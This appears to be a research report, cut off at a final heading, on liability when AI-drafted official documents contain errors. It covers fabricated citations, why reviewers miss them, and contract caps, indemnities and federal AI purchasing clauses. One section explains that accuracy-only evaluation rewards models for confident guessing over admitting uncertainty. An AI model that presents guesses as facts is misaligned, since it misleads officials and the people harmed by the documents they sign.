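# Who bears the cost when an AI-drafted public document contains a consequential error

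## How an AI error enters an official document and who can end up paying

Many people now draft official documents with generative AI, including police officers writing incident reports, lawyers writing court filings, and consultants and civil servants writing policy papers. Some of these documents contain AI-introduced errors, which are false statements that entered through AI-generated text and survived review, such as a citation to a study that nobody wrote. Somebody can lose money, or even their liberty, because of such an error. Who bears the loss depends on AI companies' contracts, the law on suing governments, and the courts' powers to cancel decisions and punish lawyers, and these rules mostly predate generative AI. The rules also matter beyond the single case, because a company that never pays for its system's errors has less financial reason to prevent them.

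Courts have the longest record of such errors. By May 2026, false AI-generated material was appearing in about five legal cases a day, up from two or three a month about a year earlier, according to a running count in Fortune (2026). Government lawyers make these errors too. Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, withdrew an AI-drafted motion in a drug case in November 2025, according to Criminal Legal News' *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*. *AI in Government & what happens without explainability* (Harris, 2025) lists two federal judges whose offices issued orders with fake quotations and fictional litigants, and an immigration agent who had ChatGPT compile an official narrative.

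Policy papers have the same problem. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, 17 days after publication, because at least six of its 67 sources did not exist, Rest of World reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency admitted that two of its threat reports contained AI-generated sources, and researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were wrong. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) examines a US case in which a federal judge found that grant notices on teen pregnancy relied on studies that did not exist. Certificates and official letters about a single property or person carry the same risk and have fewer outside readers who might notice an error.

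Nobody knows how much official text now comes from AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran about 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources through a commercial detector. It flagged almost nothing from 2021 and about 5 percent of the text in the 2026 US documents. The 5 percent figure is rough, with a margin of error from 1 to 11 percent, and the detector's maker helped fund the study. Two of the four US sources, the White House science office and Federal Register documents on AI, showed no sign of AI text.

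### Why a language model writes false things fluently

A language model, the kind of AI system behind these tools, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. This teaches it things that follow a pattern, such as grammar and the layout of a legal citation, so a fabricated citation (a reference to a case, study or quotation that does not exist, or whose content differs from what the writer attributes to it) looks just like a real one. It does not reliably teach the model facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday or the flood status of one parcel of land.

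*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The share of facts that appear only once is a standard statistical estimate of how many facts are missing from the data altogether. Official documents are full of facts that follow no pattern, such as what an officer saw or what a judge held.

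These results describe a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Later stages remove many errors, but developers then compare models largely by accuracy, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports how two of the company's older models performed on a set of short factual questions. One declined to answer 1 percent of them, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The other declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The first model ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

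Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Anyone certifying that a house will not flood would want a much higher penalty.

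The proposal came partly from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the problem as fixable and argues that models can avoid false answers by declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a similar account of the incentives and adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. However, it treats some baseline rate of fabrication as unavoidable.

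Connecting a model to a search engine or database helps prevent fabricated references, but the benefit may not carry over when the connection is missing. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of several Chinese models without internet access. In all four pairs, the newer model produced more fabricated references per answer, mostly because it cited far more, although in one pair the share of references that were fake fell from 22 to 15 percent. One conjecture is that models trained with search tools learn to cite constantly and keep doing so when they have nothing to search.

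Bad input also causes errors. Axon, a police equipment company, sells Draft One, which turns body-camera audio into a draft police report. Customer reports that the ACLU collected suggest it does worse in loud places and when radio chatter overlaps the conversation.

### Why reviewers miss the errors

Someone is supposed to read the draft before it goes out, but reviewers let through even errors that a search would expose. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers against bibliographic databases and measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before chatbots. They estimate that 78.8 percent of the nonexistent references in submissions to arXiv, a repository for unpublished papers, got past its moderators, and that 85.3 percent of those in a sample of biology preprints survived into the journal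 version. The first figure is weaker evidence of failed review because arXiv's moderators do not set out to audit reference lists, but journals have editors and peer reviewers.

The fakes are also thinly spread. Most of the growth came in papers where fewer than a tenth of the references were unmatched, so a spot check mostly turns up real sources. If two of forty references are fake, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss both about three times in four. Checking for familiar names doesn't help much either, because fabricated citations often attach real authors to invented titles, a pattern that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces to early tests of chatbots.

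A wrong summary of a real source is harder to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes legal research tools that give a reasonable-sounding answer to a question, such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity, and cite a case in support. The case exists but does not support the answer, and only someone who reads the case will find out.

Checking takes time, and people skimp on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Ignorance of the risk does not seem to be the main problem. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70 percent answered that generative AI makes mistakes at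 least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking reported doing it at least some of the time. People probably overstate how often they check, and "some of the time" is a low standard for a document that a stranger will act on. Thorough checking also uses up the time that the tool was supposed to save. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, raises this problem for any model that fabricates often.

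Fabricated citations are probably overrepresented among the publicly known AI errors in official documents, because outsiders can look them up, whereas a false fact in an ordinary letter has no footnote to check.

### The parties

In an invented example, a county pays $60,000 a year for an AI drafting service. An employee uses it to write a letter wrongly stating that a parcel of land lies outside the flood zone. A buyer relies on the letter and loses $300,000.

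Several parties could end up with some of that loss. The developer is the company that builds the AI model and sells access to it. A contractor is a firm that a public body, here the county, pays for an AI tool or a finished document. The county may have bought its service from a contractor that uses a developer's model, or directly from the developer. The signer, here the employee, puts their name to the document and answers for its contents. The relying person, here the buyer, is harmed by the error and has no contract with the developer. Any of them may also have an insurer, which charges a regular premium and pays for certain losses, subject to the policy's exclusions.

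Police reports show the same chain. Axon's Draft One uses a variation of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida generated more than 3,000 reports with it between December 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI is the developer and Axon the contractor. The officer signs the report, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a process in which the officer must also review the draft. The relying person is whoever the report accuses, although that person never chose to rely on anything. The digital rights group EFF found that Draft One leaves no record of which words came from the AI and which from the officer, which can make an error difficult to trace.

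### Four kinds of loss

Correcting the document is usually the cheapest part. Staff withdraw the letter, write a new one and check other letters for the same mistake. Copies already in circulation are harder to correct. After an inquiry about nonexistent references, the World Bank took down a report that readers had downloaded 133 times, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report 'removed for review' of nonexistent references*.

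Litigation costs come next if anyone contests the error in court. An opposing lawyer bills for the hours spent searching for a cited case that does not exist, and the judge spends publicly funded time on the same search.

The loss to the person who relied on the document may be far larger than either, and correcting the document does not undo it. The buyer in the example loses $300,000, equal to five years of the county's fees for the service. A criminal defendant may lose their liberty. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law review article, traces a police report's influence through the charging decision, detention before trial, plea bargaining and sentencing. That influence is strongest in misdemeanors and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation.

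The remaining kind of cost is wasted public money. A government may pay for a document it cannot use as delivered, as happened with the consulting firm Deloitte's reports for Australia and for a Canadian province. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes the Canadian case. A government may also pay for a tool that produces no savings. The ACLU cites an early study in which AI drafting saved police officers no time.

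### Harmless and consequential errors

An error is consequential if it changes a decision, a right or a payment. A practical test is whether the outcome would have been the same without the false statement. By this test, a wrong page number in a police report is harmless, but a wrong account of who threw the first punch is consequential.

A fabricated study in the background chapter of a long report may affect nobody, but the same study, given as the reason for cutting off a grant, may decide whether a clinic stays open. Officials have an incentive to describe their own errors as harmless. When reporters found nonexistent studies in the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health in May 2025, the White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues." According to Rest of World, the report also drew wrong conclusions from studies that do exist, which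 reformatting cannot fix.

Even harmless errors have a cost. South Africa's policy was only a draft and had changed nobody's rights, but the government lost the use of the document and has to repeat the work. Lawyers also use "consequential" in a narrower sense. In a contract, "consequential damages" are losses that follow indirectly from a failure, such as the losses of someone who acted on a wrong document.

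### The legal words

A contract generally binds only the people who made it. The county has a contract with the seller of its drafting service, but the buyer of the land does not.

Someone without a contract can sometimes sue for negligence, meaning carelessness that breaches a duty to another person and causes them harm. If the claim succeeds, the court orders the defendant to pay damages, which is money meant to make up for the loss.

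Contracts often settle in advance who will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs if a named kind of claim arises. A liability cap limits the total a seller can owe, often to the fees paid over the past twelve months. Under such a cap, the county could recover at most $60,000 from the seller of its drafting service, however much the letter had cost.

Public immunity wholly or partly protects governments and their officials from claims for damages. It can defeat a lawsuit even when everyone agrees that the official was careless.

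Courts also have powers that do not compensate anyone for acting on a false document. A sanction is a penalty for misconduct in a case, such as a fine on a lawyer who files a fabricated citation, an order to pay the other side's fees or removal from the case. Setting aside an official decision or document means cancelling or blocking it because the public body made it unlawfully. That may be most of what a clinic that lost a grant needs, but it does little for the buyer, because cancelling the letter does not stop the land from flooding.

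## What AI developers' standard contracts say about errors

The county in the flood-letter example would first check the contract for its drafting service. Developers publish their standard contracts online, and a customer who does not negotiate accepts them by signing up. Large public buyers can sometimes negotiate changes, but a small county probably accepts the standard terms.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern sales of its Claude models to businesses and public bodies. The current version dates from June 17, 2025, and was still in place on October 21, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms and the changes made to them. OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on January 1, 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). It covers the business versions of ChatGPT and the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. Its main limits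 on liability are the same as in the May 2025 version.

### The customer has to check the output

Under the May 2025 text, OpenAI's customer is "solely responsible" for judging whether output is accurate and suits its purpose. Anthropic leaves the customer to decide whether a person should review output before anyone uses or shares it. Its customers also acknowledge that factual statements in the output may be false and that nobody should rely on them without an independent check, and they must tell their own users the same. In the county's case, the users are the employees who draft letters. The clause does not seem to require the county to warn the buyer who receives a letter, because the buyer never uses the service.

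The acknowledgement also helps the developer in a dispute, because a county that has agreed in writing not to rely on unchecked facts will struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on one.

One argument for this arrangement is that the county has the flood maps, knows which parcel the letter concerns and can guess what the buyer will do with it, while the developer has none of this information. However, reviewers often miss errors, and under the contracts the county is in the same position whether its employee checked the letter carefully and missed the mistake or never checked it.

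Users of products for professionals have the same duty. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and must not rely mainly on its output when making decisions about a patient. Customers of OpenAI's financial tools accept that output may be inaccurate or out of date and remain responsible for their decisions. Users of its agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, are responsible for what the agents do and must supervise them in proportion to the risk.

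### Developers do not promise accuracy

A warranty is a promise in a contract about the quality of what the seller supplies. If the promise is false, the customer has a claim without having to prove that the seller was careless.

OpenAI gives business customers one warranty about how its services work, which is that they will match their documentation in all material respects. If a tool documented as drafting text produces a fluent letter with the wrong flood zone, it has probably still matched its documentation. Under the same agreement, OpenAI does not guarantee the accuracy of customer content, which includes the output.

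Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its corporate rules. It provides the service "as is" and disclaims any promise that output is accurate, complete or free of errors. In its terms for US federal buyers, Google makes no representation about content that customers reach through its services. Google Cloud's earlier *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, from 2023, stated more bluntly that these early products were not intended for meeting a customer's legal or regulatory obligations.

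All of these companies also disclaim implied warranties, which American sales law would otherwise add to a sale automatically. One is merchantability, meaning that a product is fit for its ordinary use. Another is fitness for a particular purpose, which can arise when the seller knows why the buyer needs the product and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment. Without the disclaimer, a county might have used the second warranty against a company that marketed a tool specifically for official letters.

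The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal agencies adds a warranty that Anthropic developed its services, and intends them to operate, in line with its model cards, which describe each model. This version keeps the disclaimer of accuracy.

### Which losses count, and up to what amount

Even if the county could bring a claim despite the lack of a warranty, two other contract terms would limit what it could recover. One excludes certain categories of loss, and the other caps the total recovery for the rest.

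OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude liability for consequential, incidental, special and indirect damages, even if they knew such losses were possible. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service, so a county that paid a surveyor to redo the work might be unable to recover the surveyor's fee.

Both companies then limit their total liability to what the customer paid over twelve months. OpenAI counts the twelve months before the event that caused the liability. The cap covers the whole agreement, so if the county sends two bad letters in the same year, one cap applies to both.

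The companies differ more in their exceptions. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the three in OpenAI's current agreement: gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and the customer's own payment obligations. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, well beyond an ordinary mistake. The May 2025 text also lifts its exclusion of indirect losses for gross negligence, breaches of confidentiality, and failures by OpenAI to follow its own security measures. So if OpenAI leaked the county's files because it had not followed those measures, the county could claim its indirect losses up to the cap. It could not claim them for a false statement in a letter unless OpenAI had been at least grossly negligent.

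Anthropic lists only one exception to its liability limits, for indemnities. The limits expressly apply to negligence and product liability. They contain no exception for gross negligence, although the law may create one.

The evidence for Google is thinner. A machine-generated report from SaaSGuard (2026) quotes a liability cap of twelve months' fees from Google Cloud's terms. The cap for free services is $5,000, according to ConductAtlas' *Free Services liability capped at $5,000*.

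Companies outside AI use such clauses too. ConductAtlas finds clauses of this broad type at 281 of the 343 platforms it follows, including a retailer and a telehealth company. The count combines several kinds of limit on liability, so it mainly shows that such limits are common in online contracts.

Sellers defend the caps as part of the price. Anthropic's terms describe the limits as an essential basis of the bargain. Suppose the county sent a thousand letters a year and one letter in a thousand contained an error costing $300,000. A seller that paid for every such error would expect to pay $300,000 a year on a $60,000 contract, and would have to raise the price about sixfold to break even. That explains why a seller would refuse unlimited liability, but it is a less convincing reason to promise nothing about accuracy, since a seller could make a narrow promise and cap what it pays for breaking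 it.

### Personal accounts

An official may also use a personal account, perhaps because the office has not bought a service. Consumer terms then apply, and their caps are much lower. The last column of the table shows the cap for someone who has paid $20 a month for at least a year.

| Consumer terms | Cap on the company's total liability | Free account | $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
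| Anthropic, October 2025 | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |

These figures come from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and, for Google, ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap and Exclusions*. Google makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI and Anthropic state generally that their limits apply only as far as the law allows. Anthropic excludes both direct and indirect damages, so its cap matters mainly if a court or arbitrator refuses to enforce that exclusion.

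OpenAI also forbids using output about a particular person in ways that have legal or other significant consequences for them, including decisions on housing, insurance and legal matters. Such uses are close to the core of official work. A police officer who pasted notes into a personal ChatGPT account and filed the result as an incident report would probably breach this rule. The flood letter is a harder case because it concerns a piece of land, although the buyer's insurance and mortgage may depend on the letter.

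The rule is hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's products for public employees. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) list learning assessment among the proper uses of ChatGPT for Teachers, but forbid using output about a person for educational decisions that could materially affect that person. A teacher who drafts a pupil's assessment with the tool could easily fall under both provisions. The teacher accepts the terms on the school's behalf, and the liability cap can be as low as $100.

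Anthropic's consumer terms require every user to indemnify the company against losses arising from their use of the service or from a breach of the terms. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. If an employee opened a ChatGPT account in the county's name and had authority to do so, that clause might apply to the county.

### Developers do cover copyright claims

The same companies make a much stronger promise about intellectual property, such as copyrights, patents and trademarks. If a third party sues a business customer, claiming that the AI's output infringes these rights, the developer will defend the customer and pay any resulting damages, subject to conditions.

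Anthropic's indemnity covers both the model's output and the data used to train it. Google Cloud describes separate indemnities for training data and generated output. OpenAI's main agreement covers claims that its services infringe, and its service terms extend that coverage to output for customers of the API and of the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. Microsoft makes a similar promise to paying customers, the Customer Copyright Commitment.

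The usual liability cap does not apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's indemnity. Suppose the county's drafting service produced a leaflet that copied pages from a published guide, and the publisher won $300,000 in court. If the county met the conditions, the developer would owe the whole $300,000. If the same service wrongly stated that a parcel lay outside the flood zone, and a court ordered the county to pay the buyer $300,000, the developer would not have to cover the judgment. A fabricated citation usually wouldn't be covered either, since citing a nonexistent study rarely infringes anyone's rights.

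At least one developer has broadened its indemnity without changing the wording of its instruction that customers check facts before relying on them. The May 2024 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) limited the indemnity to patents, trade secrets, trademarks and copyright, while the 2025 version covers any intellectual property right.

The intellectual-property promise has many conditions, and a public office could fail several of them without noticing:

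- The product must qualify. Anthropic covers only paid use. Google covers a published list of services, which Google Cloud maintains, and leaves out use on free tiers or credits, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. OpenAI excludes beta services, and the wording of its output indemnity does not reach ChatGPT Business, the version of ChatGPT outside its Enterprise group.
- The customer must not have known, or had reason to know, that the output infringed. Google also withdraws cover if the customer keeps using the output after the rights holder complains.
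- The customer must have used the safeguards. OpenAI's cover lapses if the customer switched off or ignored its citation and filtering features.
- The customer must have had the right to use whatever material it put into the system.
- The claim must not concern a trademark that the customer used in trade. Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from putting a patented invention described in the output into practice.
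- The customer must report the claim promptly and let the developer control the defence. Under Anthropic's terms, a failure to do so ends the cover if it seriously harms the defence.

Another condition conflicts with the duty to check. OpenAI's output indemnity does not apply where someone has modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Anthropic's exclusion removes cover only to the extent that the claim arises from the change. An official who follows the advice on accuracy will correct the draft, paste it into the office's letter template and add local details. On a literal reading, OpenAI's indemnity might then not apply, even if the official never changed the copied passage.

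### When the customer has to protect the developer

Under the May 2025 text, OpenAI's business customers must also indemnify it against third-party claims related to customer content, which includes output. If the buyer of the flooded house sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the county to pay its lawyers and any damages. The liability cap would not protect the county, because it does not apply to either side's indemnities. The county might therefore owe OpenAI $300,000 plus legal fees, though it could recover at most $60,000 under the agreement.

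Anthropic's version is narrower. The customer must cover claims related to what it typed in, or to a use that broke certain Anthropic rules. If the employee entered the wrong parcel number, Anthropic could argue that the buyer's claim related to the input. The clause would be harder to invoke if the number was right and the model got the flood zone wrong. According to ConductAtlas, Google changed its corresponding clause in October 2026 to also include breaches involving AI agents.

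Many public bodies cannot lawfully promise to pay an unknown future sum. The federal version of Anthropic's contract drops the customer's indemnity for agencies subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars federal officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. Whether a county can agree to an indemnity clause depends on state law.

### Tools built on another company's model

Public bodies often buy a product that a contractor has built on a developer's model. Two contracts then matter, one between the developer and the contractor and one between the contractor and the public body.

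Software companies tend to pass the developer's warnings on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause that appears in three software agreements. It binds the software company's customers to Anthropic's current commercial terms and repeats the warning about unchecked facts almost word for word. A county that signs such an agreement takes on duties to a developer it never paid. It is less clear what the county gains, because Anthropic's liability cap refers to fees the customer paid for Anthropic's services. If the county paid only the software company, Anthropic could argue that the cap is zero.

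The protection against copyright claims may not extend to the contractor's customers. The December 2024 AI terms of IPsoft, a software company, did not guarantee that output was accurate, and they excluded claims that output infringes intellectual property from the company's indemnity. Its customers had less protection than someone buying directly from a large developer, unless they could negotiate better terms.

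Resale is a little different because the reseller passes on the developer's own product. The contract that Google Cloud (2026) filed for the British government's G-Cloud purchasing scheme applies Google Cloud's terms to customers who buy through an independent reseller. Anthropic's federal terms set the cap at what the reseller paid Anthropic for the customer's use, which would be less than the agency paid if the reseller added a margin.

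Axon's Draft One, which police departments use to draft reports, runs on a variation of ChatGPT. OpenAI's standard agreement requires its customer to cover third-party claims related to the customer's own applications. If Axon accepted those terms and a person wrongly accused in a Draft One report sued OpenAI, Axon would have to cover OpenAI's costs. A company of Axon's size may well have negotiated different terms. The police department's rights would depend on its own contract with Axon.

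### Where courts may refuse to enforce the terms

The companies acknowledge in their terms that the limits apply only as far as the law permits. Anthropic chooses California law for business customers outside Europe, and OpenAI does the same in its consumer terms.

Under California's Civil Code, no one can contract out of responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to another person or their property, or breaking the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule also invalidates clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. The court left businesses free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract. A wrong flood zone is much closer to an ordinary breach, since nobody at the developer intended the error or knew about the letter.

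A customer might get around Anthropic's terms by proving gross negligence, even though the terms contain no exception for it. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), which concerned a child's drowning at a city-run camp, the same court generally refused to enforce advance releases from liability for gross negligence. It defined gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary care. The argument for applying this rule to a customer's financial losses is weaker. The customer would also have to show that a developer that warned about errors and worked to reduce them had been that careless. Evidence that the company knew of a specific fault and hid it would help the customer much more than the error itself.

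Courts can also refuse to enforce terms that are unconscionable, which broadly means that the bargaining was unfair and the result very one-sided. A county with its own lawyers would have a weak case, though it could argue that shopping around would not have helped because the main developers offer similar terms on accuracy.

American sales law also lets a buyer escape a limited remedy that "fails of its essential purpose", such as a promise to repair a machine that nobody can repair. Both OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent this by stating that their limits apply even then. Courts have disagreed about how much effect such wording has, and they do not always apply sales law to online services.

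In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 can require a company's standard limits on liability to be reasonable, even in contracts between businesses. But Anthropic's terms require British customers to arbitrate in Dublin under Irish law, so a British council might first have to argue about whether the Act applies. Consumers generally have stronger protection, but an official drafting public documents may not count as one.

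There may be few public rulings on these terms, because OpenAI and Anthropic both require their business customers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Arbitrators' decisions are often confidential, so one customer's win would not necessarily help the next.

These clauses bind the customer, who agreed to them, but not the buyer of the land, so the cap does not limit what the buyer can claim. Anthropic's limits cover negligence, but only for claims between Anthropic and its customer.

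### The flood letter under these terms

Suppose the county bought its service directly from a developer on the standard business terms for $5,000 a month, and the buyer has won $300,000 from the county. Even if the county recovered the full $60,000 that the cap normally allows, it would have to pay the other $240,000 itself.

The county would probably recover much less. If the employee wrote the letter after the county had made four monthly payments, the cap under OpenAI's formula would be $20,000. The county would also have to show that the developer had broken a promise, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises accuracy. Under OpenAI's terms, the county's best argument would be that the service failed to match its documentation. That might work if the tool ignored a flood database it was supposed to consult, but not if it simply wrote a false sentence.

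Even if the developer had broken a promise, it would argue that the $300,000 is a consequential loss, because it arose from what the buyer did with the letter. The county could reply that paying for false letters is a direct result of buying a tool that writes them. Lawyers dispute the line between direct and indirect loss in many kinds of contract, and the county might win the point. If it lost, it could claim only small items, such as the staff time spent correcting the letter and perhaps part of the month's fee. If two employees each spent a day on the correction at $400 a day, the claim would be for $800 plus any part of the fee the county could recover, and few counties would start an arbitration for that amount.

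If public immunity defeated the buyer's claim, the buyer would bear the loss. The county would have even less to recover, because it would not have paid the $300,000, so the developer's contract would hardly matter.

To recover the full amount under OpenAI's terms, the county would need to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which lifts both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses. If the employee had written the letter with a free personal account, OpenAI's consumer terms would limit a claim by the employee to $100.

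## What a government can recover from its suppliers and consultants

The county in the flood-letter example could recover little because it had accepted a developer's standard terms, which don't guarantee accuracy and limit what the developer owes. Public bodies with more buying power can change such terms, and national governments sometimes write their own. What a public body can recover also depends on what it bought. When it buys an AI tool, its own employee drafts and signs the document, and the seller can argue that the software worked normally. When it buys a finished report that a consultancy drafted with AI, a false statement is a defect in the product itself.

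### Terms that US federal agencies cannot accept

In September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, reached a 27-month agreement with OpenAI. It gives agencies discounted access to ChatGPT models and charges them by use (Jamison 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). If a contract like this capped the supplier's liability based on the past year's fees, an agency that used the tool lightly could recover very little, even if a document it drafted with the tool did great harm.

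Federal law overrides one common contract term. OpenAI's standard agreement requires business customers to cover certain third-party claims. A federal agency that agreed to this would be promising to pay an unknown sum, which the Anti-Deficiency Act generally forbids. A 2013 notice in the Federal Register warned that many software licences contained indemnities that could put the government in breach of the Act if it agreed to them.

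The government responded with a standard contract clause, *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013). It strikes any such indemnity from the supplier's terms, and an employee who clicks "I agree" does not bind the agency to it. GSA's version, *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2018), also covers future fees, penalties, interest and legal costs. An agency can still promise an indemnity if a statute expressly authorizes it and the agency's rules specifically allow it, as the law firm Jackson Kelly explains in *Interim Rule Addressing Open-Ended Indemnity and Unauthorized Obligations Is Now Final*.

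Suppose a federal agency had sent the flood letter and the buyer sued OpenAI for $300,000. OpenAI could not use its standard indemnity to make the agency cover the claim. But the rule that prevents this does not give the agency a claim against OpenAI for its own losses.

### The 2025 memorandum on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets general federal policy on buying AI in its memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The memorandum, dated April 3, applies to contracts from solicitations (invitations to bid) that agencies issue at least 180 days later, from September 30, 2025. It says agencies should, where practicable, see a tool tested in conditions close to those in which their staff will use it. It also strongly encourages them to define what they are buying by its performance.

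A performance requirement in a contract might allow a drafting tool to state the wrong flood zone in no more than one letter in a thousand when the right zone is in the agency's own database. If the tool did worse, the agency could show a breach, which a customer on standard terms usually can't do. The memorandum leaves the figure, and what the seller owes for missing it, to each contract.

The policy does not cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, so some common ways of drafting with AI fall outside it. Agencies decide whether a product qualifies for this exception by asking whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The policy would probably cover word-processing software that an office uses mainly for its AI functions, but probably not software whose AI suggests text and corrects spelling. Many officials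 will first draft with AI by using a new feature in software they already had, and it may be unclear whether the policy covers that.

The policy also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, such as a chatbot that a consultancy uses to draft a policy report. However, OMB told agencies to consider whether a particular solicitation should require bidders to disclose their use of AI.

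### GSA's AI clause is now in force

GSA has gone further with its own contract clause for large language models. It published a first draft on March 6, 2026, and a second in June, which drew more than 75 comments. At the end of September it issued the final text as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, and officials may add it to existing contracts, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA also planned to add it to its Schedule contracts, the pre-negotiated agreements that many agencies buy from, in an update set for November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

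Unlike the developers' standard terms, the clause sets an accuracy standard, though a weak one. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy when users ask for factual information. The standard applies to the contractor's efforts, so one false sentence would not prove a breach. The agency would have to show that the contractor failed to do something a reasonable company would have done, such as fixing a fault that customers had already reported.

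The wording on uncertainty is stricter. The contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", and on a literal reading the phrase "reasonable efforts" does not qualify this duty. A contractor might be in breach if its model had no data on a parcel and still confidently named a flood zone. The contractor would reply that the whole sentence is about model design and that no design catches every case. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) treats both duties as matters of reasonable effort, and GSA may well intend that reading.

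The government may also run its own automated tests for truthfulness on the system its staff use. The contractor must report any material change that makes output less truthful, along with the negative effects it found, within seven days of identifying the change. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency at least 30 days with both versions, or 15 for a minor update. Zava, who writes about running AI systems, notes that if the contractor depends on another company's model and that company retires it, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor.

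These rights help an agency catch a bad tool before it produces many bad letters. They may also help trace an error afterwards, since a contractor whose system records its intermediate steps and retrieved sources must make a summary available. The summary could show whether a drafting tool had looked up the flood map.

Despite these rights, the agency can recover only a limited amount of money. It may suspend use of the model at any time, which limits future harm. If it ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may owe the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25 percent of the order's value, or $15,000 on a $60,000 order. This provision does not cover what someone lost by relying on a letter.

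That liability began in a political dispute. The March draft made contractors pay decommissioning costs if they broke "unbiased AI principles", which came from a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI. The liability had no cap, and contractors had no chance to fix the problem first, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final text drops most references to those principles, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that an administration could still read the accuracy wording broadly to push a political agenda on suppliers. A vague duty of accuracy is harder to apply fairly than a measured error rate, and it gives the agency less to rely on if the supplier contests a breach.

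GSA's clause overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, as Wiley notes. A developer could hardly rely on its "as is" wording to avoid making reasonable efforts. But the ordinary liability cap probably survives unless the agency negotiates it away, because a limit on how much the developer pays does not obviously conflict with a duty to make efforts.

Under general purchasing rules, the long-standing federal clause for commercial purchases includes a warranty that what the contractor delivers is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract, a warranty that developers normally disclaim. But the same clause frees the contractor from liability for consequential damages caused by defects in anything the agency has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Agencies can negotiate changes to both terms. If they don't, an agency that accepted a drafting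 tool and then lost money on a false letter would face the same argument about indirect loss as the county.

### Model clauses for other public buyers

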